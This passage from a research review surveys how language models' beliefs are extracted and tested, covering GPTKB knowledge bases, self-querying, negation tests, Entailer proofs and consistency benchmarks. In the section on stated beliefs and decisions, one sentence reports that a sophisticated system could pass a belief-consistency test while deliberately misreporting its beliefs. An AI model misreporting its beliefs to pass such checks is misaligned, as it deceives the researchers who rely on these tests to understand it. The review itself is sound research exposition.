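At its strictest setting, the critic discarded more than half of the acceptable triples along with the bad ones, reducing them from about 5.1 million to about 2.4 million. Some of the bad triples contained awkward phrases, but others combined sensible phrases that didn't fit together, such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". The critic had to assess both phrases together to catch these.

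GPT-3 scored 73.3 per cent on the students' test, lower than any student. This is odd, because even the student trained without a critic had learned only from GPT-3's output. West and colleagues suggest that the student may benefit from specialising in one kind of knowledge, but they leave the question open. The teacher in this comparison also seems to have been the cheaper version of GPT-3 that wrote the inferences, not the largest version.

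The filtered collection is a good source of common sense but a poor record of what GPT-3 believed, because the critic learned from people and keeps the statements that people would accept. Nobody checked whether GPT-3 would accept them too. People also disagree about what counts as common sense. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object to the usual practice of scoring models against a single set of human labels, because it treats human common sense as uniform. The acceptance rate West and colleagues used, based on the majority vote of three raters, has this weakness.

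### How GPTKB follows names

Availability bias is weaker in distillation than in LAMA because GPT-3 generated the events. But West and colleagues still chose the seven cause-and-effect relations, and left physical and temporal common sense for later work. In GPTKB, which Hu and colleagues built in 2024, the model also chooses the relations, and its answers determine what it is asked about next.

1. The procedure starts from one subject. The researchers chose Vannevar Bush, an engineer who foresaw something like hyperlinks, but almost any well-known subject would do.
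2. A prompt tells the model to list everything it knows about the subject as triples. It suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for obscure ones, because without this guidance the model wrote similar numbers for everyone. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list.
3. The same model sorts the objects of those triples into named entities (people, organisations, works of art and so on) and everything else, such as dates and descriptions.
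4. Each new named entity becomes a subject, and the procedure returns to step 2. It reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
5. When the questioning stops, a program merges relations that have different names but seem to mean the same thing, such as "instanceOf" and "isA".

For the merging step, the program compares each relation with all the more common ones and finds the one whose name is closest in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. It merges the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

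threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this relation) ÷ log(uses of the most common relation), kept between 0.75 and 0.95

If the most common relation has 3 million uses, a relation with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of about 0.86 to merge, while one with 1,000 uses needs only 0.75. The threshold is lower for rarer relations because they are more likely to be stray variants.

The first version, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples on 2.9 million entities. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in the summer of 2025. This run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples on 6.1 million entities. Merging cut the number of relations from 936,000 to 381,000. The researchers stopped both runs after ten rounds, so the totals are not estimates of everything the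 models knew.

### The audit of version 1.5

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare sampled triples from this collection with web search results. It classified 75 per cent as true and another 5.5 per cent as plausible but unconfirmed. Hu and colleagues separately checked 100 triples by hand and also found 75 per cent correct, with 14 per cent wrong and the rest impossible to decide.

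Accuracy did not fall as the procedure moved to more obscure entities. Of 50 triples that the auditors could not verify as correct, 32 had a real subject but the wrong object. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Nine had dubious relations, probably because of faulty merging rather than mistakes by the model.

Ghosh and colleagues compare the 75 per cent with GPT-4.1's 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple-choice, whereas the GPTKB prompt encourages a model to keep listing facts, which may well lead it to include less certain claims.

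The audit's consistency checks cover duplicate names, missing reverse relations and mismatched types. The auditors used relations such as "alsoKnownAs" to find 112,000 subjects linked to 124,000 alternative names that have their own entries, so at least 2 per cent of the entities are duplicates.

If Ann is Bob's spouse, Bob is Ann's spouse, but only 16 per cent of the spouse triples in GPTKB have a counterpart in the other direction. Among the 20 most frequent two-way relations, the highest share was 23 per cent, for sibling triples. The procedure might have missed counterparts that the model knew, so the auditors took 100 spouse triples that lacked one and asked GPT-4.1 for it directly. The model gave the missing name in 9 per cent of cases, gave nothing in 13 per cent, and made something up in the other 78 per cent.

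Ghosh and colleagues' test supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. To name Bob's spouse, a model has to recall the name, which is hard if Bob is obscure. They do not report asking whether "Ann is Bob's spouse" and "Bob is Ann's spouse" are true, and GPT-4.1 might have answered yes to both. The 16 per cent is therefore not a consistency score in the sense of 1 − τ, because a statement can be missing from the collection without the model rejecting it.

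The mismatched types also reflect how the triples were recorded more than what the model believes. In over 4,000 family triples, a fictional character has a real relative or a real person has a fictional one. For instance, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* becomes the historical Eliza Hamilton once the procedure queries the model about her by name. The "children" relation sometimes holds names and sometimes a number, though both could be correct. Merging relations also created some false patterns. Combining "founder" with "founder of" made a one-way relation look two-way. Unlike belief stores with constraint solvers, GPTKB has no step for finding and removing contradictions.

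### Repeat runs and a newer version

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the procedure finishes by itself and whether it gives the same result twice. They restricted it to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs finished. But when they asked about Babylon in ten languages, the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours, generating ever longer names for things already covered. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model, Teuken, didn't finish even in English.

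The repeat runs were similar in size but differed in content. Only about a third of the names found in either of two Babylon runs appeared in both. When near-identical names were counted as matches, 58 per cent of the names in one run had a match in the other, and popular entities matched more often than obscure ones. Giordano and Razniewski raised this share to 75 per cent by keeping only the names that three runs had in common. A single run is a sample of what can be extracted from a model, so a fact's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks that fact.

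Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, addressed the confusion over names when they built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1. Each entity now has a short description, which distinguishes Munich the city from *Munich* the film. Identifying entities by name alone gives the eurozone 365 members. Adding descriptions reduces the count to 30, much closer to the true figure of 21.

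The new collection has 38.4 million triples on 1.6 million entities, and people who checked 200 of them found 94.5 per cent true. This is hard to compare with the earlier 75 per cent because the model, the method and the way of judging all changed. In a pilot without the descriptions, people rated 83.5 per cent of GPT-5.1's triples true, so the better model probably explains only part of the increase.

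### From famous names to everyday life

GPTKB is mostly encyclopaedic by design. Hu and colleagues prompt the model to return nothing if the subject isn't a named entity, so "bird" and "spoon" can never be subjects. They restricted the procedure to names because their early attempts ended up collecting translations and facts about words. In a random sample of 1,000 entities from version 1.5, Ghosh and colleagues classed 60.0 per cent under humanities, 23.8 per cent under arts and 0.2 per cent under science. About a fifth of all the entities are people.

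The 75 per cent accuracy therefore can't be assumed to hold for common sense, and GPTKB can't show whether GPT-4.1 treats "birds have gills" as true. The missing spouses are more relevant because, although who married whom is encyclopaedic knowledge, the rule that marriage is mutual is common sense, and the model often failed to produce the facts that follow from it.

Applying the same procedure to everyday knowledge would be difficult. A name like "Vienna" looks much the same wherever it appears, so a program can tell when it has already covered Vienna. But common sense involves phrases such as "take a nap", which people can word in many ways. Bosselut and colleagues point out that commonsense knowledge doesn't fit neatly into a scheme of known relations between well-defined entities.

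Some recent projects avoid the problem by using language models to find commonsense knowledge in existing texts. *TComQA* (2025) did this for everyday facts about time, with a precision above 80 per cent. However, a collection made this way reflects the texts rather than what the model already knew.

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, did draw on a model's own knowledge. They prompted GPT-4o for if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on 65 subtopics ranging from food to weddings and funerals. Over three rounds, the model then broke some statements into smaller steps and generated what would happen next. When a new action closely resembled one already in the collection, a program replaced it with the existing phrase, roughly as GPTKB merges relations. The researchers ran the whole procedure in English and again in each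 country's language, and kept 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

Two native speakers from each country judged whether each sampled statement was correct and whether it was specific to that country rather than true almost everywhere.

| Country | Correct, in English (%) | Correct, in local language (%) | Specific to the country, in English (%) | Specific to the country, in local language (%) |
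|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9 | 85.2 | 80.8 | 59.1 |
| Egypt | 89.2 | 82.8 | 56.9 | 13.4 |
| England | 96.6 | – | 40.0 | – |
| Indonesia | 81.0 | 70.7 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| Japan | 88.3 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 55.9 |

In all four countries where the researchers could compare languages, the English statements were more often correct and usually more specific. Nearly all the statements about England were correct, though most would also apply elsewhere. This low specificity is not a fault if the aim is to collect common sense of any kind. Chains of statements were less reliable than single ones. Judges found 96.1 per cent of the English chains about Egypt coherent, but only 42.9 per cent of those about Japan.

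Tonga and colleagues also gave the statements to 12 smaller models as extra context for multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Average accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.2 points, depending on the test and on the form and language of the added text. In 2021, GPT-3's statements had raised T5's scores by much more, although GPT-3 wrote those statements for the specific question being asked.

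The researchers chose the 65 subtopics in advance, so availability bias still affects the choice of topics, though not of individual facts. Letting the model propose the topics might reduce this bias. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for exploring what a model knows. They extracted the most knowledge with Recursive Taxonomy, which repeatedly divides a subject into narrower topics. They also found that larger models consistently yielded more knowledge, and that model families trained on different data had measurably different strengths.

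## Checking whether a model believes what it has generated

Most of the systems described so far used or stored what a model wrote without asking the same model whether it was true. A model can reject a statement that it would itself generate. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. After the opening "Olives are a kind of", the model's most likely next word was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. The working definition of belief relies on the answer to the direct question, so under that definition the model doesn't believe that olives are fruit.

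### From a sentence to a label and a strength

Self-querying means asking a model whether a sentence it generated is true, with a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The model's answer labels the sentence true or false, and the labeled sentence counts as a belief.

The strength comes from the probabilities behind the answer. After a yes-or-no question, nearly all of the probability for the next token falls on versions of "yes" and "no". Rodriguez and colleagues add up the probabilities of four written forms of each word (with and without a capital letter or a leading space) and compare the totals:

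log-odds = log [p(yes) ÷ p(no)]

Suppose the probabilities of the forms of "yes" add up to 0.72 and those of "no" to 0.24. The ratio is 3, so the log-odds are about 1.1, and "yes" has 75 per cent of the combined probability. Log-odds of zero would mean "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

BeliefBank (2021) used Macaw's confidence in its yes-or-no answer as the weight of the belief. Kassner and colleagues treated the label "false" as belief in the opposite statement, so ("a poodle is a bird", false, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that a poodle is not a bird.

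Raw scores tend to crowd near 0 and 1, which causes trouble when a program has to weigh beliefs against each other. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 look almost equal, although the first leaves ten times as much room for doubt. In REFLEX, their 2023 system, Kassner and colleagues spread the scores out with a formula:

weight = e^(k(c − 1)), with k = 9

Here c is the model's confidence in the label it chose.

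| Confidence (c) | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 |

The formula keeps beliefs in the same order of confidence, but it can change which ones the program keeps when they conflict. Suppose a belief with a confidence of 0.99 conflicts with two beliefs at 0.90 each, and the program drops whichever side has the lower total. With the raw scores, it drops the single belief, because 0.99 is less than 1.80. After rescaling, it drops the pair, because their total is now 0.81 and the single belief has 0.91.

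Kassner and colleagues chose k = 9 by tuning REFLEX on a set of science questions. Because the weights are set to suit the system, a weight of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41 per cent of such beliefs are true. BeliefBank made a simpler adjustment, multiplying every confidence by the same tuned constant. This changes the weight of beliefs relative to rules, but not relative to each other.

### The negation test

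If a model answers "true" to almost any statement, it will also endorse almost everything it has written. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) report in *Maieutic Prompting* that GPT-3 answered "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". They checked 100 questions by hand and found a good number of similar errors, along with cases in which GPT-3 rejected an explanation it had written.

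Their remedy is to ask the model about each statement twice, once as it stands and once negated. A program can produce the negation by adding a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that", or the model can write it. The statement passes only if the model labels one version true and the other false, and it then keeps the label the model gave the original version.

Jung and colleagues also use the two answers to work out how strongly the model holds the belief. For a statement E,

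belief weight = [p(True|E) − p(True|not E)] ÷ [p(True|E) + p(True|not E)]

where p(True|E) is the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about E. The weight runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the model favours the negation. The table works it out for three invented cases, assuming that the rest of the probability goes to "false".

| Case | p(True) for the statement | p(True) for its negation | Negation test | Belief weight |
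|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.92 | 0.08 | Passes as true | 0.84 |
| Unstable | 0.90 | 0.70 | Fails | 0.13 |
| Model rejects both | 0.04 | 0.01 | Fails | 0.60 |

Ordinary self-querying would score the stable and unstable statements almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.90, while the belief weight separates them clearly. But the weight can't replace the test. In the last row, the model answers "false" to both versions, yet the weight is fairly high because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Maieutic prompting avoids this problem by applying belief weights only to statements that have passed the test.

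A false statement can pass the negation test. A model that firmly believes bats are birds will accept that statement and reject its negation. A failure is also hard to interpret, since models of that period often handled negation badly and the wording may have caused the failure.

### Entailer's two checks

An explanation can be flawed even if the model believes every sentence in it, because the sentences may not support the answer. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) therefore has its model check the reasoning as well as the facts. The model, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, runs inside a program that tries to prove each possible answer to a question.

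1. The program turns an answer into a statement, such as "A paperclip is made of metal", and the model writes premises that might entail it: "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal".
2. The model scores each premise by self-querying. The premise about the paperclip scored 0.995.
3. The model then scores the step from premises to conclusion, which means judging whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. The paperclip step scored 0.998.
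4. The program multiplies these scores. If the premise about steel scored 0.99, the whole proof would score 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 0.983.
5. The program compares the proof's score with the model's direct score for the conclusion and keeps the higher one. It can also try to prove the premises in the same way.

The two checks catch different mistakes. An early version of Entailer supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The step is valid, but the second premise is false. The finished system supported the claim that new leaves begin to grow in autumn with the premises that old leaves begin to fall in autumn and that new leaves begin to grow. The premises have no serious errors, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The check on the step should have rejected this proof but didn't.

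Proofs help most when the model is uncertain of a conclusion but confident in the reasons for it. For example, Entailer was uncertain whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. A proof adds little when the model can retrieve the fact directly, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet.

Overall, choosing answers by their proofs made no significant difference to accuracy. On OBQA, a multiple-choice science test, Entailer scored 75.2 per cent both with and without proofs. On QuaRTz, another such test, it scored 75.4 per cent with proofs and 74.1 per cent without. The proofs were useful because they let people see the reasons for an answer. Six people compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from Macaw for 100 correctly answered questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the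 premises in over 70 per cent of Entailer's proofs and 34 per cent of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90 per cent of Entailer's premises correct and only one definitely wrong. These figures probably overstate the quality of Entailer's proofs, because they leave out the questions it got wrong.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when it used a proof. They attributed 33 per cent of these failures to false beliefs, 20 per cent to faulty questions and 47 per cent to bad reasoning. The most common reasoning error was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion. Checking whether the premises entail the conclusion does little to catch this error, because a statement does entail itself.

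Tafjord and colleagues call a proof "truthful" if the model believes its premises, whether or not they are true. But the model learned to make these judgments partly from crowd workers' labels for 7,013 premises and 3,391 reasoning steps, so a high score partly reflects what those workers would accept, as well as what T5 had learned from general text. Entailer also has no way to handle a model that endorses two contradictory statements.

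### When generation and endorsement disagree

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how common such disagreements were. If they had asked each model only whether its own answers were right, a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score. So for factual questions, they had the model write one correct answer and one misleading one, then pick out the correct one. For sums, they had it write a right and a wrong answer, then judge whether a given answer was right. A model that guessed would be consistent half the time.

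GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 per cent of the time on average, but its scores varied widely by task. It scored 95.3 per cent on factual questions, 75.6 on arithmetic and 52.0 on a task that involved writing in character. Of these, the factual questions are the closest to common sense. Some inconsistencies occurred because the model didn't write the intended answer. For example, a model told to get a sum wrong may get it right by accident.

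Consistency was easier to improve than accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, on examples in which its answers and judgments already matched. This raised its consistency from 60 to 93 per cent but improved the accuracy of its judgments by only 6.3 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues set a stricter standard. The more likely a model is to write an answer, the more likely it should be to endorse that answer, across the whole range of possible answers. For Gemma-2-2B on questions about categories, the correlation between the log-odds of writing an answer and the log-odds of endorsing it was 0.76 overall, but only 0.55 among true statements and 0.45 among false ones. Training the model to rank its endorsements in the same order as its completions raised the overall correlation to 0.94. But the model became slightly worse at telling true statements from false ones, with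 its score falling from 97.0 to 93.5 on a scale where 50 is chance.

Some of the gap they measured may not be a fault. Gemma-2-2B agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of", probably because "dog" is more natural. Someone who knows that poodles are mammals would also say "dog". This is another case of reporting bias. The chance that a model writes a sentence depends on whether people would bother to say it as well as on whether it is true, so a direct question is a better test of belief.

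The usual problem in much newer models is that they endorse facts they can't produce. To study how this happens, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could give it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to give the answer declined faster than their ability to recognise it.

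Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested leading models on real facts. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. Letting models reason for longer did not close the gap. *UQ* (2025) reports something similar for very hard questions. Between OpenAI's o3-mini and its stronger o3, accuracy rose faster at judging other models' answers than at answering the questions. A collection such as GPTKB, which records only what a model can produce, therefore probably misses many claims that the model would accept.

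But a "yes" can also be misleading. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models stopped giving the old answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said "yes" to both the old and the new. The training text did not state that the old answer was now wrong. A belief store that checked only one of the two answers would record a "yes" and miss the conflict.

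GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with the weekly American music chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The smaller versions of these models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, so a "yes" from a small model deserves particular caution.

### Stated beliefs and decisions

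People rely on their beliefs when making plans, so a fuller test of whether a model believes something has to look beyond its answer to a yes-or-no question. Two 2026 studies, both co-authored by Bryan Wilder, compare the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used four medical tasks. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the cases of fever and crying in children came from statistical models built by a pediatrics expert. For 200 cases in each task, the researchers asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. They asked it in a separate conversation to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, so that it couldn't simply match its decision to the number it had just written. They did this five times for each case.

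Their main test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 have the disease more often than the other 80, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Formally, the decision should be statistically independent of the patient's true condition, given the stated probability. The test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

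All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To see how much information the stated probabilities were missing, Yamin and colleagues used a separate program to predict each patient's true condition, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision together.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error when the program also sees the decision (%) |
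|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 |

The margin of error on this average includes zero for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The missing information therefore seems modest for the stronger models and considerable for Llama 4 Scout.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's decisions consistently shift in one direction as its stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases clearly broke the pattern. The other six results were compatible with decisions that sometimes stay the same as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated belief. They add that a sophisticated system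 could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from several answers instead of relying on the stated probability alone. Thirteen of their 16 questions about each case called for a decision, and twelve of these came in matched sets of three. In one set, they separately asked the model to act if the probability was above 33 per cent, to decide whether to act if missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and to decide whether to take a bet at 2 to 1. Anyone who wants the best average result would make the same choice in all three.

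Weaker models responded differently to the three wordings and often needed a higher probability before they would act on a bet. In the strongest models, these effects had largely disappeared, and the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs.

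The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yamin and colleagues show that the stated probability omits some information, while Smolin and Wilder show that a single number can still predict most of a strong model's answers. Both find that stronger models come closer to the ideal. Smolin and Wilder also found that capable models' decisions typically contained little extra information about the true outcome.

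Their study gives a reason not to treat one answer as a fixed property of the model. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about each case five times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A self-query in a fresh conversation may therefore not recover the belief a model was acting on in an earlier one. This effect could well be smaller for settled facts, such as that poodles are dogs, than for hard predictions.

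The evidence on everyday knowledge is less encouraging. The tests with impossible requests showed that a model can state a commonsense belief plainly and act against it a moment later.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look for beliefs there by training a probe, a small program that reads the activations and predicts whether a statement is true. Yamin and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Azaria and Mitchell and by Marks and Tegmark, in which probes could tell true claims from false ones. A probe might reveal knowledge that a model doesn't put into words. But Yamin and colleagues object that many probes learn from statements people have already labelled true or false, which brings in outside information and makes it harder to treat the result as the model's own belief. A probe can rely on anything in the activations that separates the two groups of statements,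 which could be something other than truth, such as whether most people would agree with them. To count the result as a belief, researchers would also need evidence that the model uses the same information when it answers questions or makes decisions, which is one of the four criteria Herrmann and Levinstein proposed.

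## How consistent models' stated beliefs are

A self-query gives one answer about one statement, so researchers measure consistency by asking a model linked questions and counting how often its answers conflict. These tests use the model alone, without a belief store to record its earlier answers or a program to repair them.

| Relation | What stays fixed | What changes | What counts as an inconsistency | Subject matter of the 2026 tests |
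|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The meaning of the question | Its wording | A different answer | Mostly formal logic |
| Negation | The fact in question | The word "not" | An answer that ignores it | General facts, invented worlds, images, formal logic |
| Implication | The thing in question | The claim, from a fact to its consequence | Accepting the fact but not the consequence | Categories such as dogs and mammals, formal logic |
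| Probability | The case and the evidence | Which of several linked events the model rates | Numbers that cannot all be right together | Share prices, labels for texts, elections |
| Stability | The question | The surrounding text or conversation | A changed answer when nothing relevant has changed | Mostly general facts, some everyday knowledge |

Each test has its own scoring method, which makes the figures hard to compare with each other or with Macaw's consistency score from 2021.

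### Rewording

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known early test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote several fill-in-the-blank sentences for each fact, like those in LAMA, and checked whether a model chose the same word every time. Models of the day, such as BERT, often didn't.

Newer models handle simple rewording well. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 original questions and four variations of each, which a model could answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". One original gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Some variations only rephrase the question. Others add one "not", add two, or replace the rule with its contrapositive, which here is "if the ground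 is not wet, it is not raining". Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026 without giving them worked examples.

| Model | Original right (%) | All five right (%) | Rephrased (%) | One "not" (%) | Double negation (%) | Contrapositive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 |
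| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 |

Each of the last four columns compares the original question with one variation. These columns seem to count consistent answers whether or not they are correct, because several figures are higher than the share of original questions the model answered correctly.

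The gap between the first two columns of figures is less serious than it looks. A model that answers each question correctly 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all five right only 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are close to that level. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is much worse, and its mistakes are concentrated on the contrapositive and double negation. Rephrasing alone caused few problems for any model.

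Most of these questions are formal logic exercises in everyday words. They test whether a model can follow the premises it has just read, and we learn little from them about its beliefs about rain.

### Negation

In Kassner and Schütze's (2020) negated version of LAMA, models such as BERT tended to complete both "Birds can [gap]" and "Birds cannot [gap]" with "fly".

Some models from 2026 still make a similar mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open questions both normally and with a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the questions a model had answered correctly in normal form and measured how often it wrongly gave the same answer to the negated version. Averaged over six sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52.0 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 39.7 per cent of the time. On the two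 sets about general facts, the rates were 44.7 and 56.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 33.7 and 49.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

The six open models in the study were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these models and found that a negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as Paris when the question is about capitals. The model still gives the original answer if support for it is strong enough.

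These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the models' beliefs are. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that replies "Madrid" may have interpreted the question as asking for the capital, rather than claiming that Madrid isn't the capital.

Yes-or-no questions make this misunderstanding less likely. When Gu and Chen added a single "not", as in "Is the ground not wet?", the models' answers were consistent with each other at least 92 per cent of the time.

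Questions with several negations are harder. Gu and Chen's 50 groups of five questions on nested negation include a question that stacks three negations on the statement that cats are mammals. GPT-5.4 got all five questions right in 50 per cent of these groups without reasoning, and in 94 per cent with high reasoning effort. The difficulty is in untangling the sentence, which many people would also need a moment to do, and the low score without reasoning is no sign that GPT-5.4 doubts that cats are mammals.

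### Implication and related facts

*Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) was an early test that used everyday knowledge. It tested whether a model that answers a CommonsenseQA question correctly also knows the related facts in ConceptNet. For a question that mentions books and schools, one such fact is that books are used for school. This relation is looser than implication, because a related fact only has to share concepts with the question and need not support the answer.

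For each question, the researchers tested the model on a set of related facts and an equal number of false statements, which they made by replacing part of a fact with a random word. They then measured how well the model's score on these predicted whether it would get the main question right, which they call conceptual consistency. Conceptual consistency generally rose with model size, but it was fairly low for all three model families they tested, which included models of up to 66 billion parameters.

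Part of that rise may come from the measure, average precision. Even if a model's background knowledge didn't predict which main questions it got right, its average precision would about equal the share it got right. More accurate models therefore tend to score higher, whether or not their knowledge is more consistent.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested strict implications between categories, such as that a golden retriever is a mammal if it is a dog. They didn't ask the models any questions. They measured how likely each model was to continue "A golden retriever is a" with "dog" or with "mammal", and converted the results into probabilities that each continuation is valid. The rule fails only if "dog" is valid and "mammal" is not, so

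P(rule holds) = 1 − p(dog) × [1 − p(mammal)]

If each continuation had a 50 per cent chance of being valid, the result would be 0.75. An example counts as consistent if the model scores above 0.75.

Larger models were less consistent. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, was consistent on 79.7 per cent of examples, and the 12-billion-parameter version on 45.2 per cent. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 families showed the same trend.

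The formula helps explain this. A model that gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.6 to "mammal" gets 0.64 and fails, while a model that gives 0.3 to both gets 0.79 and passes. A small model can therefore pass by giving a low value to the claim that a golden retriever is a dog. The consistency score 1 − τ avoids this problem by leaving out rules whose condition the model doesn't believe.

Richardson and colleagues also found that larger models increasingly favour the more specific word. Reporting bias is probably the reason, as it was with poodles. The researchers warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. All 12 models were base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a current chatbot would say if asked directly.

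Gu and Chen's questions better show how newer models handle implications, but only when the question states the premises. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in 86 per cent of the groups on propositional logic, which covers rules like the one about rain. It scored 84 per cent on conditional fallacies, which invite invalid conclusions, such as that it must be raining because the ground is wet. High reasoning effort raised these scores to 100 and 98 per cent.

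But it also cut the score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 to 20 per cent, which left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged at 86.6. The model had started to answer "cannot be determined" when the answer was clear. It gave this answer to 119 of 250 questions, always wrongly, and in 24 of the 50 groups it did so even for the original question. Much of the fall may therefore come from the model being too cautious on every version of a question, which makes its answers wrong but not inconsistent with each other.

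Checking small groups of questions can also miss conflicts that appear only across a larger set. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) measures such conflicts between answers to questions about the same case file.

### Probability

Probabilities can reveal smaller conflicts between a model's stated beliefs than yes-or-no answers can. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens should equal the sum of their probabilities.

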